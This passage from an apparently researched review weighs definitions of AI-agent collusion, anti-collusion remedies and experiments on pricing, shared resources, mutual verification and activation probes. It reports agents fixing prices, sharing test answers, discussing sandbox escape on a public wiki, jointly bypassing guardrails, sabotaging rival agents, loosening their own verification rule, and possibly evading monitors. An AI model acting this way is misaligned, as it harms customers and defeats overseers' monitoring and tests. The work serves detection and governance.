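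Human societies mostly handle that problem with rules for particular settings. Dafoe and colleagues give the examples of students who share answers in an exam and reviewers who ask for payment in return for a favourable report. Schools teach students to work together but forbid it in exams. Drexler's proposal similarly changes the conditions under which AI systems work and leaves their general abilities alone. A very cooperative agent could then be useful in a trade negotiation but have little opportunity to collude when used as a checker.

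Rules work better if agents are inclined to follow them, so it is important to distinguish what agents can do, which researchers call their capabilities, from what they tend to do, their propensities. The distinction appears in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for grant proposals in an area that the foundation marks as high priority. The call is for theory and experiments on how far differential development is possible, including whether a given capability helps or harms cooperation overall, so the central question of the approach is still open. The foundation is particularly likely to fund measures that separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones.

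The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists more than two dozen properties that could affect how interactions between agents turn out, including altruism, patience, skill at deception, and willingness to punish others for breaking norms. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who wrote it and helps run the foundation's grants, does not say which are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where it is deployed. Patience, for example, kept up both the fish stock and the sellers' prices. Tilli also expects commercial pressure to produce some of these properties whatever researchers recommend, in which case the practical task is to limit the risks from agents that have them.

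### Early attempts to measure the difference

Several studies from 2026 bear on whether the separation can work. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers gave language-model agents tasks in which one agent could help another without any disadvantage to itself. Some models failed to help even when instructed to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes cooperated less. The researchers distinguished agents that lacked the skill to help from agents that had it but did not use it. Clear protocols helped the first group, and tiny rewards for helping changed the behaviour of the second.

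This is encouraging for differential development because it shows that what AI systems can do and what they tend to do can vary separately and respond to different remedies. It also weakens the argument that AI systems will become cooperative simply by getting smarter. If they won't, work on cooperation could make a real difference, but researchers would also be partly responsible for its harmful effects.

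*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) treats cooperativeness as something an agent can have too little or too much of. In one scenario, an agent that defends computer networks can fail by refusing to share information that other defenders need, or by merging its work with theirs so closely that it breaks its own organisation's rules on isolation. In a purchasing scenario, an agent is too cooperative if it gives up something important to keep a partnership going. This measure is more useful than counting cooperative choices, but it mainly compares an agent's behaviour with its principal's mandate. Two pricing agents that raised prices for their owners' benefit might score well, even though their customers would be worse off.

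An agent that recognises a deal is unfair may still take part. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which twelve language models could accept an unfair way to collude with another agent. Models sometimes acknowledged the unfairness and accepted anyway, and their choices varied with their objectives and with how the researchers described the offer. This is a bad sign for the exam-room approach, which needs agents to apply a rule even when nobody points out that it is relevant.

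Developers also need to know why an agent cooperates. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, distinguish an agent that values its group's success for its own sake from one that helps others only because they share its goals. The two can behave identically until the interests of the group's members diverge. If a developer then rewards one copy for exposing another's mistakes, the agent that cooperated only because of shared goals should stop, while the one that values the group should continue. Giving agents opposed goals, one of Drexler's main safeguards, would therefore work against agents that only share goals but might fail against those that value the group. Perrault and Wilder note that the public evidence about the OpenAI incidents is not enough to tell which kind was involved.

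Perrault and Wilder propose telling motives for cooperation apart by changing one feature of a situation at a time. For example, a researcher can vary whether the other agent will find out about a helpful act. If the agent helps less when the act is secret, it was probably hoping for something in return. They tested this approach in a simulated economy where agents complete tasks to pay for their own computing and shut down permanently if they run out of credits. Different frontier models cooperated for substantially different reasons. But changing how the task was framed could alter a model's behaviour dramatically, so they expect any one set of results to be a limited guide to new settings.

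To test differential development directly, researchers would train agents in one of the candidate abilities, such as making multilateral commitments, and then measure whether the agents had also become better at threatening each other or colluding against outsiders. These four studies provide some of the tools for measuring this, but they evaluate how agents behave and do not show that training can improve the desired abilities without also improving the harmful ones.

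## Where definitions draw the line between cooperation and collusion

Testing whether cooperative training also makes agents collude requires a way to recognise collusion, and so does banning it. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which give roughly the same results for cartels but different results for other, equally likely cases.

### Five tests for collusion

Dafoe and colleagues worry about cooperation that harms people outside the group, as when criminals become better organised. They use "collusion" mainly for cooperation that undermines useful competition. They consider competition useful when it rewards effort, reveals private information and puts resources where they do the most good. Students who share answers in an exam, for example, make it harder to tell what each of them knows.

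Hammond and colleagues count any unwanted cooperation between AI systems as collusion. They acknowledge that the word usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, but they use it more broadly because simple algorithms may have no intentions and existing law may not yet cover what those algorithms do. Their definition also includes "jointly misaligned" agents, which share a bad goal. Two sellers must resist the temptation to undercut each other before they can collude, but these agents face no such temptation.

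Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, were building a detector, so they needed a definition they could check against a record of events. In their definition, a group colludes if all its members have communicated with each other, directly or through go-betweens, and all then take an action that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, classes as harmful. At least one party outside the group must also end up worse off. Ideally they would also require that the agents would not have acted this way without the communication, but they dropped that condition because checking it means rerunning events with a message removed, which is not always possible.

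*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, relies on rules instead. It defines collusion as a strategy that agents discover while running, that serves their own goals, and that a shared governance agreement prohibits. Such an agreement is the set of rules organisations accept when they put their agents into a common environment, like the terms of an online marketplace.

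The fifth test comes from researchers who reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had left each other messages on a German wiki. They ask whether agents gained an advantage in a way their developers did not intend. The researchers thought these agents had, because the task was supposed to let the agents read the internet but not write on it (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*).

### The same four cases under each test

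Suppose two sellers' agents keep prices high by watching each other, without exchanging messages. In a second case, agents share answers to a test meant to measure what each can do alone. In a third, delivery robots let one another through at narrow points on a pavement, which speeds up everyone's deliveries. In a fourth, a warehouse manager orders two agents to switch off a smoke alarm that keeps interrupting work, and the agents confer and both refuse.

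The verdicts below are inferences from the definitions, not rulings by the researchers.

| Is it collusion? | Silent pricing agents | Sharing test answers | Yielding in traffic | Joint refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hammond and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on whose wishes count |
| Rose and colleagues | Yes, if they see each other's prices | Yes, if the operator classes it as harmful | No | Depends on who judges the harm |
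| Reid and colleagues | Yes, if the rules forbid it | Only between different owners' agents, and if the rules forbid it | No, unless the rules forbid it | No, unless the rules forbid it |
| Investigators of OpenAI's agents | Unclear | Yes | No, if developers planned it | No, if developers wanted such refusals |

The pricing agents never talk, but the definition by Rose and colleagues counts observing another agent's past actions as a form of communication, so two sellers who can see each other's prices meet the condition. The developer's intentions are the least helpful guide here. In an example from Reid and colleagues, each business tells its agent to maximise profit, and the agents arrive at high prices by themselves. The owners wanted the profit, probably never thought about how the agents would get it, and have little reason to complain afterwards.

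AI agents have already shared test answers, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Most of the definitions count this as collusion, because it misleads the tester and everyone who relies on the result. Reid and colleagues don't when all the agents belong to one developer, because they reserve "algorithmic collusion" for agents that act for different principals. They classify agents that cover for each other or defeat oversight under coordinated deception. Only the labels differ, but two agencies that used different labels would report different numbers of collusion incidents.

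The robots are the easiest case, but judging them by the developer's intentions can still lead to an odd result. If they learned to yield on their own, they gained an advantage in a way nobody intended, and would literally count as colluding. Hammond and colleagues would presumably approve of their behavior, since they cite driving agents that failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle.

The tests differ most on the refusal. The agents conferred and then disobeyed, which the manager did not want but the warehouse workers presumably did. Counting all unwanted cooperation as collusion therefore requires deciding whose wishes matter. For Rose and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the platform's operator or the workers decide if the refusal is harmful. Dafoe and colleagues can most easily conclude that the refusal is not collusion, because the people it protects have far more at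 stake than the manager.

### Secrecy, intent and communication

None of the five tests requires secrecy, although the everyday meaning of "collusion" suggests it. Rose and colleagues take this point from Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), who argue that the harm occurs whether or not the agents hide what they are doing. It can also be hard to say what is secret. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes the agents' messages as secret, but they were on a public site. Secrecy is still useful as evidence of collusion, since agents that hide an arrangement may have a reason to.

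Defining collusion by intent raises more problems. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) think it nearly impossible to prove whether a language-model agent meant to coordinate or happened on a strategy that worked well. Reid and colleagues avoid the question by using "collude" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without making any claim about what goes on inside the agent. The investigators of OpenAI's agents avoid it too, but they need to know what the developer intended. That is easier to establish in principle, because developers can write their intentions down, but outsiders still rely partly on guesswork. The investigators thought the agents had a web-lookup task, while Ars Technica described the exercise as probably a test of hacking ability.

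Foxabbott and colleagues tried to do without intent by using payoffs. They compare two sets of strategies, an old one π and a new one π′, and write *U* for how well a party does. The new strategies are "weakly collusive" for a group of at least two colluders if

*U*(π′) > *U*(π) for every colluder, and *U*(π′) < *U*(π) for every victim.

They are "strongly collusive" if, in addition, both sets of strategies are stable, meaning that no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the earlier example, moving from low to high prices benefits both sellers at the buyers' expense, so it is at least weakly collusive. Low prices are always stable, but high prices are stable only if the sellers are patient enough, so the move is strongly collusive only for patient sellers.

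Rose and colleagues object that this reintroduces intent, because it assumes that each agent has known and consistent preferences, which language models may not have. They also point to the Hugging Face hack, where the victim was a company outside the game, no agent was worse off, and it is unclear whether any agent was better off. This criticism seems fair for language models but has less force for pricing agents, since their owners' profits are a good measure of who gained.

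Rose and colleagues also object that Foxabbott and colleagues leave out communication, without which agents are only coordinating. But they count watching another agent as communication, so the condition excludes very little. It matters mainly when agents act alike without having observed each other. Two copies of one model, for example, might both open with a high price on their first day in a market. Rose and colleagues would call that coordination, though customers pay the same as they would under collusion. Hammond and colleagues could call it collusion if it was unwanted, and they note that a common cause can align agents' decisions as well as messages can. However, a definition with no such condition could treat two umbrella sellers as colluders because both raised their prices when it rained.

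### Harm to outsiders or disobedience to developers

Some of these tests protect outsiders, and others protect whoever gives the agents their orders. In an evaluation of an AI system's abilities, both kinds of test usually give the same answer, because the public relies on the developer's result. They give different answers when the developer or owner profits at customers' expense. A pricing agent that follows its owner's orders may then count as colluding under the first kind of test but not the second.

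The definitions also give different answers in the warehouse case. If disobedience makes cooperation collusive, two agents that agree to leave the smoke alarm on against orders are colluding. That is hard to accept when the order is plainly dangerous. Still, a developer has some reason to worry about agents that decide together which orders to follow, because next time they could both be wrong. Two agents that refuse separately also give the manager two opinions instead of one. A sensible rule might let each agent refuse openly but not organise others to refuse, though that rule would be about oversight and have little to do with harm.

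A harm standard has its own difficulty because almost any agreement hurts someone. In the earlier fishing example, limiting the catch left the firms and the villages 11 per round better off in total. Suppose one fish shop loses 1 because there is less fish to sell. Everyone together is still 10 better off, but the shop is an identifiable victim, so the deal counts as weakly collusive under the payoff definition. The definition used by Rose and colleagues has the same problem, since it requires only one party outside the group to be worse off. For simplicity, they classify every action as either collusive or at least harmless to everybody, which leaves out deals that help many people and slightly hurt a few. This is acceptable in an experiment where the researchers choose the actions, but a law would have to specify how much harm is too much and whether benefits to others can make up for it.

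Somebody has to make that judgement. Dafoe and colleagues write from the point of view of a social planner who cares about everyone's welfare, but no such planner exists. Probably for that reason, newer definitions leave the judgement to developers and platform operators, who have interests of their own. For example, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale might not object to higher prices.

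The rules of a shared agreement do not always settle whether agents are colluding, either. In the example by Reid and colleagues, the marketplace's terms forbid "price collusion", but applying that rule still requires a definition of collusion.

### The boundary problem

Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation. They connect it with the task of telling coordination from correlation. Agents with similar training data, similar designs or the same market information can behave alike without any arrangement between them. So an investigator who sees two prices rise together has to find out whether the agents coordinated and, if so, whether the coordination did harm.

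Idowu and colleagues argue that strict monitoring punishes useful cooperation and lax monitoring misses collusion. To illustrate the first problem with made-up numbers, suppose a regulator screens 1,000 markets, 20 of which contain colluding agents. The screen catches 90% of the markets with collusion and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so almost three quarters of the alarms are false, even though the screen classifies most markets correctly. Idowu and colleagues sensibly propose responding in stages, with more scrutiny after a weak signal, audits and restricted communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only when confidence is high.

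They also suggest judging agents against a separate baseline for each field, based on how agents there would behave under normal competition, instead of using one threshold for all fields. For petrol stations, one could build the baseline from costs and past margins. They admit that nobody may know what normal competition looks like for new uses of AI.

*Colosseum* (2026) shows how much easier the problem becomes when the baseline is known. The researchers gave agents cooperative tasks modelled on office work, such as dividing jobs within a software team. They set these up as mathematical problems with an explicit best joint solution, so they could measure regret (the shortfall from the best result) and the advantage that a coalition of agents gains. They could therefore judge agents by their actions as well as their messages to each other. However, the tasks involve single decisions and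 a goal that all the agents are supposed to share, whereas sellers in a market have no common goal from which to work out the right prices.

Most of the paper by Idowu and colleagues is about preventing collusion or responding when it is suspected. They sort the methods used against collusion among people into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and look for a counterpart to each for AI agents. Their work is conceptual and includes no new experiments, and the proposals differ in how much they depend on being able to tell collusion from cooperation.

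Sanctions depend heavily on how collusion is defined. An operator could lower a colluding agent's reward, cut off its communication channels or ban it from the platform. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which platforms' pricing agents learned to collude until the researchers penalised prices above the market average. With a large enough penalty, collusion almost disappeared. But such a penalty would also punish an honest seller whose product is better and more expensive. Bans have a different problem, which has no good solution yet: a developer might slightly change a banned agent and enter it again as a new one.

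Leniency has worked well against human cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, while the European Commission fined other members €2.93 billion in total. An AI agent can confess only if it has some internal notion of colluding, and Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent that drifted into high prices may have none. They describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) that avoids this problem by rewarding a price cut instead of a confession. The first seller to cut its price is guaranteed extra revenue, but the guarantee pays out only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs.

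The two-seller example shows why this could work. A seller that undercut got 15 once and then 6 in every round of punishment, compared with 10 per round for keeping the price high. Suppose the guarantee tops the 6 up to 10. With a discount factor of δ, undercutting is now worth

15 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

while keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − δ), which equals 10 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Undercutting is better by 5, however patient the seller is. If both sellers understand this, high prices never get established and the guarantee never has to pay. Agents might instead learn to take turns at colluding and collecting the reward, as Idowu and colleagues warn.

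Market design needs the least agreement about what collusion is, because it changes the conditions for everyone and requires no accusation. The European Commission once took this approach with container shipping lines when it had them stop publishing non-binding plans for future price rises but did not fine them. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest sealed bids, delayed information about competitors and a mix of different underlying models. Such restrictions also hamper useful cooperation, but that probably does less harm in a marketplace for competing sellers than among agents that share a river.

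### Which test a regulator could apply

A regulator can't do much with "unwanted cooperation" until somebody decides which cooperation is unwanted. The developer's intentions are also a poor basis for a case, because the company under investigation holds the best evidence of them. If developers had to state beforehand what their agents may do together, the regulator would have that evidence, but it would then be enforcing a rule and wouldn't need to prove intentions.

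Regulators ultimately care about harm, which economists can sometimes estimate, but the estimates vary. For the German petrol stations, Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, while Reid and colleagues give roughly 36% for markets with two or three. Such studies also need years of data and show coordination only indirectly.

The definition by Rose and colleagues requires a record of communication, which is easy to get when watching public prices counts as communication. It does not require proof that the communication changed anything, so it could include sellers who merely reacted to the same costs. Their detectors look for collusion in a model's internal activity, but a regulator could examine that activity in a closed model only with the developer's help.

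The rule-based test of Reid and colleagues looks the most workable because the rules are written down and a marketplace already has its sellers' price histories. In their example, the sellers exchange no messages, but the agents' written reasoning may show that they expect rivals to follow a price rise. If it doesn't, the marketplace can look for matching rises across many sellers. Reid and colleagues recommend requiring companies to hand over monitoring data, since those that profit from collusion won't volunteer it.

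For this to protect customers, a public authority would have to choose the rules with harm to outsiders in mind, and each rule would have to describe conduct instead of forbidding "collusion". One possible rule is that an agent may not keep its price high because it expects a rival to retaliate against a cut. A regulator with access to the agent could test for this by running it again in the same situation, but telling it that the rival's price is fixed for the next month. Idowu and colleagues propose this kind of replay under changed conditions for audits. An agent that had only been avoiding a price war should now undercut the rival, while an agent whose price was high because of its costs should keep its price the same. An agent that recognised the test might behave differently in it.

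This approach works only where there are rules to break. Reid and colleagues expect many agents to meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them all. General laws still apply to the agents' owners, but Hammond and colleagues note that those laws may not cover every form of AI collusion. Where they don't, a regulator could document the harm but have no rule to enforce.

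## What experiments show about agents that cooperate and collude

Rules for AI agents protect customers only if the agents follow them or someone penalises violations. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and also whether agents cooperate when people want them to. Most of the experiments test only one of these behaviours.

### Claude agents as rivals and colleagues

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the broadest set of tests, in which the AI company put its own Claude models into markets and shared software projects. In the market, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit by selling goods that cost them 10 wholesale. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched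 each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Anthropic also counts the silent price-matching as collusion. Matching alone doesn't prove it, because sellers with equal costs who compete hard also end up at the same price, close to 10. The evidence for collusion depends on how far above 10 the prices stayed, but Anthropic doesn't report that or how many times it ran the game.

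The agents cooperated much less reliably when Anthropic wanted them to. It had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game together, and all the games were bad. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept writing conflicting changes and then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

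In another test, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in areas where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the same areas, the two methods yielded about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computing.

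Anthropic also gave agents conflicting goals. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. With the newer model, Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with the conflict unresolved. Mythos agents, however, often locked the others out before negotiating.

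Some of the truces are hard to classify as cooperation or collusion. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest version of the program, and the losers then gave up their own language. The agents cooperated well and ended a destructive fight, but they also decided among themselves whose instructions to drop. That would count as collusion if the term means disobeying the people in charge.

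All the agents in a run were copies of one model, and Anthropic expects agents from different developers to behave less uniformly. Being copies did not always help the agents cooperate. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. This counts against the hope that copies will cooperate because each expects the others to choose as it does.

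The company Emergence AI makes a more alarming claim. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reported that the company had run eight simulations of leading models and that agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions. Eight simulations are enough to show that agents can do this, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject because, as Tech Monitor notes, it builds agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses.

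The company had published an earlier set of five simulated societies in May 2026, each run by a different model. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the society run by Claude was the safest, while the one run by Grok had 180 crimes and died out within four days. Because each model ran only one society, chance could explain some of the difference.

### A written ban compared with fines

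The simplest way to stop agents from colluding would be to tell them not to. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a Cournot market with two firms that each made two goods. In this standard economic model, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. They were repeating an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which language-model agents had divided such a market between them without exchanging messages.

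The numbers from Lin and colleagues show why dividing the market is tempting. If the two firms together make *Q* units of a good, its price is 100 − *Q*/2. Each firm can make one of the goods for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the costs are the other way round for its rival. A firm with unit cost *c* whose rival makes *r* units does best by making

*q* = 100 − *c* − *r*/2.

When both firms follow this formula, the cheaper producer of each good makes 46.7 units and the other makes 26.7. The price is then 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes only the good it produces more cheaply, its most profitable output is 60 units. The price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800, at the buyers' expense.

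Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a separate program monitored the public record of output and responded to suspicious patterns with warnings, then with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort with a temporary suspension. Agents could regain good standing, and they received a notice of their status every round.

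The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They ran each condition 90 times and rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Rated strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Rated severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

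The ban made almost no difference on average. It seemed to help with pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents, whose rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but the rating for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Fines lowered the rating in all six pairings, with a large overall effect of 1.28 standard deviations. They did not end collusion, though. The program issued 427 fines and took action of some kind in 81 of the 90 runs.

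Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference by incentives. A ban without a penalty does not reduce the gain from colluding. A penalty deters a firm if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss, is at least as large as that gain. In the example above, the gain is about 356 per round and a 35% fine costs 630, so the fine deters the firm only if it expects to be caught at least 56% of the time. A 75% fine costs 1,350, which lowers that threshold to about 26%.

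One weakness of the study is that it rates collusion by how far the firms specialise and how concentrated each market is, compared with normal competition, and ignores what buyers pay. Lin and colleagues often saw one firm make about 80 units of a good and the other about 5. By the formula above, those 85 units would sell for 57.5 each, less than the competitive price of 63.3, yet the scale would still rate this split as severe. The fines may therefore have suppressed some specialisation that did buyers no harm. Profits did fall by 16% between the condition without rules and the one with fines, but the fines themselves account for part of that fall.

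The monitoring program also checked for concentration and specialisation, so the agents were fined for roughly the same things that the researchers then measured. The researchers acknowledge that agents could therefore appear to have stopped colluding when they had only learned to stay under the thresholds. Another warning sign was several firms changing their output in the same direction at once. Two fishing firms that agreed to cut their catch would trigger this warning immediately, so the method would need different warning signs wherever people want restraint.

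The evidence against relying on instructions alone is fairly good, and not all of it comes from markets. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* reports that models which refused an openly unfair offer to collude, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, accepted the same offer when it was described neutrally.

### Shared resources and the price of punishment

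In GovSim, the test with the shared lake, people want the agents to limit how much they take. Piatti, Jin and colleagues found in *Cooperate or Collapse* that communication was essential to this restraint. Agents also did better when a moral-reasoning prompt told each agent what would happen to the resource if everyone took as much as that agent was about to take.

Silverio et al., in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated the work and confirmed that the prompt helped, but traced most of the benefit to its numbers rather than its moral principle. Other prompts with explicit numbers also beat abstract ethical ones. Apparently many agents emptied the lake because they had not worked out how much fishing it could sustain. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) similarly attributes most GovSim failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. If that is right, much of the problem should disappear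 as models improve, even if no one makes them kinder.

Results from September 2026 are mixed. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) used a GovSim commons where agents could also change their own rules. In one version, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents lasted 10.8 rounds on average, GPT-5.4 Mini agents 10.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents 7.8. In another set of runs, every group of GPT-5.4 Mini agents and every group of GPT-5.4 Nano agents lasted seven rounds and left no survivors. The success rates come in steps of 20%, which suggests only five runs per model, and none of these models was among the strongest available. The averages are therefore a weak basis for ranking models.

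GovSim also gives every agent the same rights, which is unusual in real fisheries and rivers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* extends the test to groups in which one agent is allowed to take everything left.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes SanctSim, a related test that adds punishment. Each agent starts a round with 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool that benefits the group. An agent that contributes 5 or fewer counts as a free rider. Each agent also chooses between a group whose members can punish each other and one without punishment. An agent has to give something up to punish another, which creates a second dilemma: everyone gains when someone punishes the free riders, but each agent would rather leave that to another. The main finding was that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, became free riders.

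Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The result still matters for the comparison with fines, because an outside program did the punishing in the Cournot market, so no agent lost profit by punishing another. Agents that have to police each other face a harder problem. Their reluctance to punish could also be useful, since a price cartel depends on members who will give up profit to punish a rival that undercuts them.

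### Both behaviours in the same model

*CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms that sustain cooperation and recommends caution in applying its results because of the risk of collusion. This warning is not an experimental result, and few researchers have measured both cooperation and collusion in the same agents.

In *Colosseum*, the study of collusion within office tasks, researchers gave two agents a secret channel without suggesting that they collude. Both the pair's messages and its advantage over the other agents changed. So a feature that designers might add to help agents work together can alter how they treat the rest of the team.

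*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It used a game by Shi and colleagues (2026) in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work, ten times in a row. An agent may accept the other's work only after receiving the complete log of how it was done. But a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and the agents can send only about 1,000, so agents that follow the rule must reject the work.

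After each round, the agents learn whether the work they judged was correct, and they earn 10 points if their verdict matches. The work is correct 87% of the time, so an agent that accepts blindly can expect 8.7 points per verdict, while one that follows the rule can expect 1.3. No agents collude in the first round. After a few rounds of being told that they were wrong to reject, they start writing themselves notes that loosen the rule, and soon both accept work that neither has checked. Shi and colleagues saw this in 93.6% of their runs with ten models.

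One might try to fix this with a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra loss of λ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. If the other agent is right with probability *p*, blind acceptance still pays better whenever

λ < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 at *p* = 0.87 and 196 at *p* = 0.99, so the more competent the agents are, the harder it is to make them check each other by penalizing bad results.

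Luo and colleagues therefore trained a model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a reward that depends on evidence. The model loses a point if it accepts without the full log, but there is no penalty for rejecting. With the log, it gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict, so rejecting everything is not the best strategy when the log can be sent. During training, the agents still saw the same misleading feedback as before.

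After training, both agents accepted unchecked work in 1.0% of rounds, down from 65.0%, on ten sequences of tasks that the model had not seen in training. The agents solved their own tasks about as well as before. When the log arrived, they accepted work as often as the untrained model did. In a version where the log could be sent, the share of verdicts based on a full log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%. The effect of training also persisted when the researchers reworded the rule, changed the message limit, or paired a trained agent with an untrained one that accepted everything.

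This is the best evidence so far that developers can reduce unwanted cooperation without losing the wanted kind. It also complicates the lesson from the Cournot market, because the written rule failed at first here too, but training got the agents to follow it with no outside enforcer present when the researchers tested them.

The game is narrow, though. A computer can check whether a log arrived, but no automatic check exists for whether a price is fair. Both agents also receive the same score, so neither can gain by betraying the other, and the game leaves out the hard part of mixed-motive settings. It's debatable whether the untrained agents were colluding or just neglecting a rule that seemed pointless. Luo and colleagues report that their trained model colluded less than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6, but those models had no special training for this game.

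A stronger test would put the same agents through a price game and a fishing game, before and after training against collusion, to see whether the training makes them overfish more. Anthropic tested Claude models on both cooperation and collusion, but it did not report whether the models that made peace most readily were also the quickest to fix prices.

### Detecting collusion from a model's internal activity

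If operators cannot rely on agents to refrain from colluding, they might try to detect collusion. Rose and colleagues do this with probes, small statistical classifiers that classify a model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The researchers staged 50 scenarios in which four agents form a committee and vote between two options. They ran each scenario once with only honest agents and once with two colluders, who had a private channel and instructions to steer the vote while hiding their plan.

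Rose and colleagues recorded each agent's activations in the runs with colluders and fitted a classifier that separates colluders from honest members. The classifier gives a direction in activation space, and an agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The researchers then combined the four scores into one number for the group, for example by taking the highest score, or by subtracting the average of the lower two from the average of the higher two. They also tried methods that compare the agents' full activations.

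Accuracy is the chance that a run with collusion scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new committee scenarios, every model reached 1.00. The table gives the best of five methods on two harder tests: six unfamiliar kinds of task, such as code review, and a blackjack game with covert signals.

| Model | Unfamiliar tasks | Covert signals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
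| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The blackjack result is impressive, because a Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples of collusion. But the best method varied by model, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. With GPT-OSS-20B, the five methods scored from 0.40 to 0.99 on blackjack. Rose and colleagues also kept only the runs where both colluders carried out their plan effectively, which probably makes detection look easier than it would be in practice.

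False alarms are a problem here, as they were for the regulator screening 1,000 markets. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, the best method catches 38% of the collusion in the unfamiliar tasks. If collusion were as common as in those markets, 1,000 runs would produce about 8 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Rose and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over many interactions before raising an alarm, but they leave testing this to future work.

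Detection was weakest where nobody had told the agents to collude. The researchers tested their probes on 480 rounds of the game by Shi and colleagues, 229 of which involved collusion. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. Reading the agents' written reasons would not have helped much either, since only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds contained open reasoning about collusion. This may be because the agents had no plan to conceal. Rose and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether the agents colluded deliberately or showed poor judgement.

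It is also unclear whether the probes can tell collusion from harmless coordination. Unlike the honest agents, the colluders had talked in private, had a target, were hiding something, and had a harmful plan. A probe could pick up any of these differences, and the researchers themselves call what it finds a "deception direction". Honest runs had no colluders and therefore no private channel, so comparing them with the colluding runs can't show which difference the probe detects. Such a probe might miss agents that openly agree to raise prices, or flag agents that privately plan a pleasant surprise. Researchers could check this fairly easily by giving two committee members a private channel for something innocent, such as dividing up the reading before the meeting, and looking at their scores.

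## How advocates presented both messages to governments

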